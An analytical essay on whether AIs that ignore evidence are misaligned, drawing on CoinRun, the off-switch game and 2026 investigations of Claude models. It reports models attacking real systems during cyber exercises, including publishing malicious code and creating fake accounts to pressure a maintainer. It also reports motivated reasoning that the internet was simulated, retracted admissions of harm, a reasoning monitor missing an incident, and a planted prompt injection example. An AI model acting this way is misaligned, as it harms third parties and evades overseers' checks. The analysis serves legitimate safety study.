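With 100 cases, a rate of about 65% has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way, so the difference between the *LA4VLA* results for a missing image (63%) and an unrelated one (66%) could easily be due to chance.

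## Is ignoring evidence an alignment failure?

A test can show that a policy ignores an input without showing what kind of failure this is. A robot that misses a cup because its camera is out of focus needs a better camera. A capable system that has the evidence it needs but ignores it is more worrying.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects its limits. Under a literal reading, the robot with the unfocused camera is misaligned. A narrower test is whether the system could have used the evidence and whether its skills served something that its principals, the people it acts for, didn't want.

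The argument that ignoring evidence can be an alignment failure has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training can produce policies that ignore evidence their principals care about.
2. The training score need not show this.
3. Such policies stay competent enough to do harm.
4. Corrections and warnings reach a deployed system only as observations.
5. The system may therefore persist against both the facts and its overseers.

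### What training has to reward

The two-door room, where the left door was always correct in training, is enough to establish the first premise. Sycophantic chatbots are a less clear-cut example. These cases show that training can produce policies that ignore their observations, but not how often it does.

In their 2021 paper on agent incentives, Everitt and colleagues say that a task creates a response incentive for a variable if every optimal policy responds to that variable. Training in the two-door room creates no response incentive for the sign, because always going left is optimal. Deployment does create one, because the sign then has a value above zero, and a policy that ignores any such observation earns less than the best policy.

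The term also covers facts that the policy can't observe directly. If a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and a sign and a guard both show which one, an optimal policy can ignore the sign or the guard but not both. Every optimal policy therefore responds to the position of the prize.

Warnings are probably rare in most training. If no warning ever changes which action gets the most reward, some optimal policy ignores them all. A response incentive doesn't guarantee much either, because a policy counts as responding if its action changes in even one circumstance, and real networks are rarely optimal.

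The second premise follows from the same example, because a policy that always goes left earns the same training score as one that follows the sign. Channel ablation can still reveal the failure, but it can give wrong results, and someone has to think of the right test.

### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

A policy can ignore evidence without being incompetent, and CoinRun is the usual example. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco et al., 2021), an early version of the CoinRun study, distinguishes capability failures, in which an agent in an unfamiliar situation dies or gets stuck, from objective failures, in which it keeps its skills but behaves as if it had another goal. The CoinRun agent's failure was an objective one, because it still got past enemies and obstacles after the researchers moved the coin. In the paper, a "goal" is only a description that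 helps to predict what the agent does, and the network need not represent one.

They found similar failures in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was somewhere else. Another, trained to reach a yellow gem, chose a yellow star over a red gem. A third earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This agent responded to every key, so an agent with the wrong goal doesn't always ignore what it observes.

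I'd call CoinRun only a partial answer to the competence objection.

The agent was good at getting through levels, but it may never have learned to aim for a coin. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% to 11% of the training levels, agents ran past it less often. This shows that a network of this kind can learn the skill, but not that the original agent had it. Better evidence of an alignment failure would be a system that interprets an observation correctly in one setting and disregards it in another.

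Another objection, that the reward is at fault, holds for a model whose judge gives full marks for "Thought process:" but not for CoinRun, where the agent was rewarded for getting the coin, exactly as the designers wanted. The fault was in the training levels, which always put the coin at the end. The reward and the levels did together form an ambiguous training signal, and this matters for choosing a remedy, but the agent runs past the coin whichever part of its training was to blame.

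Koch and colleagues argue that objective failures are potentially more dangerous than failures of competence, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents while a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do arbitrarily badly. This contrast is too sharp, since their own example of an accident, a self-driving car that fails to brake, can kill people. It is more defensible to say that extra skill tends to prevent accidents but makes an agent with the wrong goal more effective.

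### Why a confident agent doesn't defer

Hadfield-Menell and others studied in 2017 when an agent would let a person switch it off. In a simple version of their off-switch game, an act is worth +1 to the person with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise. The agent can act at once, or it can propose the act and let the person allow or block it. Blocking is worth 0. The person makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring then earns

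$$p(1-\varepsilon) - (1-p)\,\varepsilon = p - \varepsilon,$$

while acting earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. Deferring is better when $\varepsilon < 1 - p$. (If $p$ is below one half, the agent should compare deferring with doing nothing, and the condition becomes $\varepsilon < p$.)

Suppose the person errs 5% of the time. An agent that is 90% sure earns 0.85 by deferring and 0.80 by acting, so it defers. An agent that is 99% sure earns 0.94 by deferring and 0.98 by acting, so it acts. The person's decision is an observation, and it has no value to the second agent, like the door sign that was right only 80% of the time.

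If the 99% is accurate, acting is also better for the person. It is a problem when the agent is confident because it disregarded evidence. Suppose it is 97% sure that an act is good and then observes something ten times as likely if the act is bad. Its confidence should fall to about 76%. At that level, deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time earns 0.71, and acting earns 0.53. An agent that ignores the observation stays at 97%, wrongly concludes that acting is better than deferring, and acts without consulting the person.

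The model assumes that the agent shares the person's goal and is only unsure what that goal is. An agent that earns +1 just for finishing gains nothing by asking, because the person can only hinder it. A trained network may also have no explicit estimate of $p$, so the game shows what a sensible agent would do but doesn't predict what a particular network will do.

### Other ways to correct a system

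The fourth premise is false as it stands. People can cut a system's power, revoke its passwords or retrain it without the system having to respond. The premise holds only for corrections that rely on the system's cooperation, such as a message telling it to stop.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because a policy that ignores one channel may respond well to another. The CoinRun agent ignores the coin, but this is no evidence of how it would treat a stop signal. The argument needs evidence about how systems respond to warnings.

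### Two investigations in 2026

Such evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems. The models had been told that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and outside systems installed it.

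The model's written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. In July, Anthropic took this at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It has since said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

To check whether the model could recognize the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged about 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation, and for the rest it did not address whether the system was real.

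Part of this difference could be reasonable. The copies hadn't read the instructions, and a good simulation would produce realistic results. But enough evidence should overcome even a confident starting assumption. Suppose the instructions justified 99% confidence in a simulation, and each sign was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would multiply the odds of the real internet by 128 and raise the probability from 1% to 56%. This is only a rough guide, because the actual signs weren't fully independent. A complete replica of the internet would explain many of them at once.

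Anthropic then restarted the model just before it committed to its plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised how often the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, with or without the added signs. A line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan in every rerun, although in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

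The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found similar behaviour in July, in tests where it deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

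*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes replays of this case in a simulator. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

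The additions didn't lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued to prepare or carry out an attack in all 25 replays, though the true rate could be as low as about 89%. But when the researchers stopped the task and asked the model directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of scope.

They also added a section telling the model not to attack, and it then continued in only 3 of 25 replays. Three is too many, but the model obeyed an explicit prohibition far more often than it acted on the facts behind it. The argument's conclusion therefore applies more to how the model responds to facts than to how it responds to its overseers.

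Position may explain why one plain statement stopped the model in Anthropic's experiment when 16 additions didn't in the other. Anthropic put its line immediately before the model's next action, while the additions were part of a long summary that also contained the model's plan. Another of Anthropic's experiments fits this explanation. A user message limiting the exercise to the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model had read. The rate fell to 55% after one more turn of the model's own activity and to 40% after three.

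These incidents also suggest that a system can disregard important evidence and still be capable enough to be dangerous. A fully open-loop policy would be too limited to be dangerous, but Mythos 5 adapted as it worked. In the incident Anthropic studied, it took 1,881 actions and looked for another route when one failed. It responded closely to whatever affected its progress and very little to signs that real people were involved. However, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to conceal anything, so the incidents are evidence of reckless persistence, not a larger plan.

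Outside controls can fail for a related reason. One monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the model has acted, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### Not noticing, not believing or not caring

A model that carries on despite a warning may not have noticed the warning, may not have believed it, or may have chosen its action without giving any weight to the outcome it warned of. Something different would change the model's behaviour in each case.

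| Explanation | What should stop the model |
|---|---|
| It didn't notice the evidence | Pointing the evidence out |
| It noticed but didn't believe it | Settling the question beyond doubt |
| It believed it but didn't care | Nothing about the facts, only a new instruction or incentive |

The models in Anthropic's September assessment seem to have failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorized the attack made the model much less likely to proceed, so its failure looks like a false belief that it had permission. It almost never checked whether it did.

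An internal research model is closest to the second row. It tested at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later saw the name of a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time.

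Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It could recognize the evidence, so inability doesn't explain its actions, but it may often not have considered whether it was harming real people. In Järviniemi and colleagues' replays, models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. A direct question makes a model think about harm, which may be why Mythos 5's answers were so much better than its actions.

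There is also evidence of motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion partly because of what it would permit. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes argued that dates in 2026 must belong to an artificial future, although it was 2026. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack. But the maintainer was real, and one would expect more bad arguments for a false conclusion than for a true one even without motivated reasoning. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did.

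Actions alone can't separate disbelief from indifference. Suppose finishing the exercise is worth 1, harming real people costs $L$, and the model thinks the target is real with probability $q$. Going ahead makes sense if

$$1 - q > qL, \quad\text{or}\quad L < \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

A model that goes ahead when it sees a $q = 5\%$ chance that the situation is real must weigh the harm at less than 19 times the value of finishing. At $q = 1\%$, the limit is 99 times. The same action could therefore come from a model that takes harm seriously but is nearly certain it is in a simulation, or from one that has real doubts but cares little about the harm.

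In one of Anthropic's follow-up interviews, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and said its next step wasn't itself harmful. The lower estimate made the same plan look more considerate. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back 7% of the time.

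To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter needs to measure what the model believes when it isn't defending its plan. One way is to show the evidence to separate copies of the model. Another is to describe the question as a private note, which raised Mythos 5's admissions of possible harm from 13% to 27%. Anthropic also tried to read the model's internal activity. Of 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, 44 showed internal signs of "this is real". But the tool used can produce fabricated readings, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

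For Mythos 5, a mixture seems most likely. It stopped its original plan after an outright statement, so facts could affect its actions, which counts against complete indifference. But it stopped only when it was nearly certain, and even a modest chance should be enough to stop an action that could harm strangers. It therefore gave the evidence too little weight. Lack of ability doesn't explain this, because the model could read the evidence correctly when it had no plan to protect.

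The two organizations don't fully agree on the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but they didn't become more frequent as training went on, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause. The bias might have come from an earlier stage, or the reward might have preserved it without increasing it.

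### Newer models

Newer Claude models do better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues ran a broader test with 100 simulated exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it didn't go through with an attack.

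| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

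The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it expected to fail. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have tried.

The improvement in the newer Claude models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, whereas the newer models raised the possibility much more often. They may have become more careful, or better at recognizing tests. GPT-6 Astra's attacks, by contrast, may overstate what it would do to real people, because it stated correctly in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. In Anthropic's replication, too, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

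One result suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to its reinforcement learning, models showed less biased reasoning on a test that wasn't part of the training.

### When a model should ignore what it reads

People don't want a model to act on everything it observes. An agent that searches the web may open a page containing a planted instruction to forward the user's private email. A good agent ignores the instruction. This isn't a failure by the definition used here, because obeying has no value for the user.

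But the agent shouldn't ignore the text entirely. It shouldn't follow the text as a command, but it should treat it as good evidence that somebody has tampered with the page. A careful agent would then trust the page less and perhaps tell the user.

Telling the two apart is harder with warnings. Anthropic's statement that the system was live on the public internet appeared in a tool's output, where an attacker might also plant text. An attacker could forge a warning to stop a useful agent. Training a model to distrust such text might make it disregard true warnings too, though neither investigation tested this.

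The two mistakes are usually not equally harmful. If ignoring a true warning is $L$ times as harmful as stopping for a false one, the agent should stop whenever the probability that the warning is true exceeds $1/(1+L)$. For $L = 19$, that threshold is 5%, so an agent can have good reason to pause and ask even when it strongly doubts the warning.

An agent can pause only if it has a way to do so. Anthropic's internal research model began attacking outside systems after its assigned target had shut down and it could no longer complete the exercise. In a rerun, Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It quit every time, within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.
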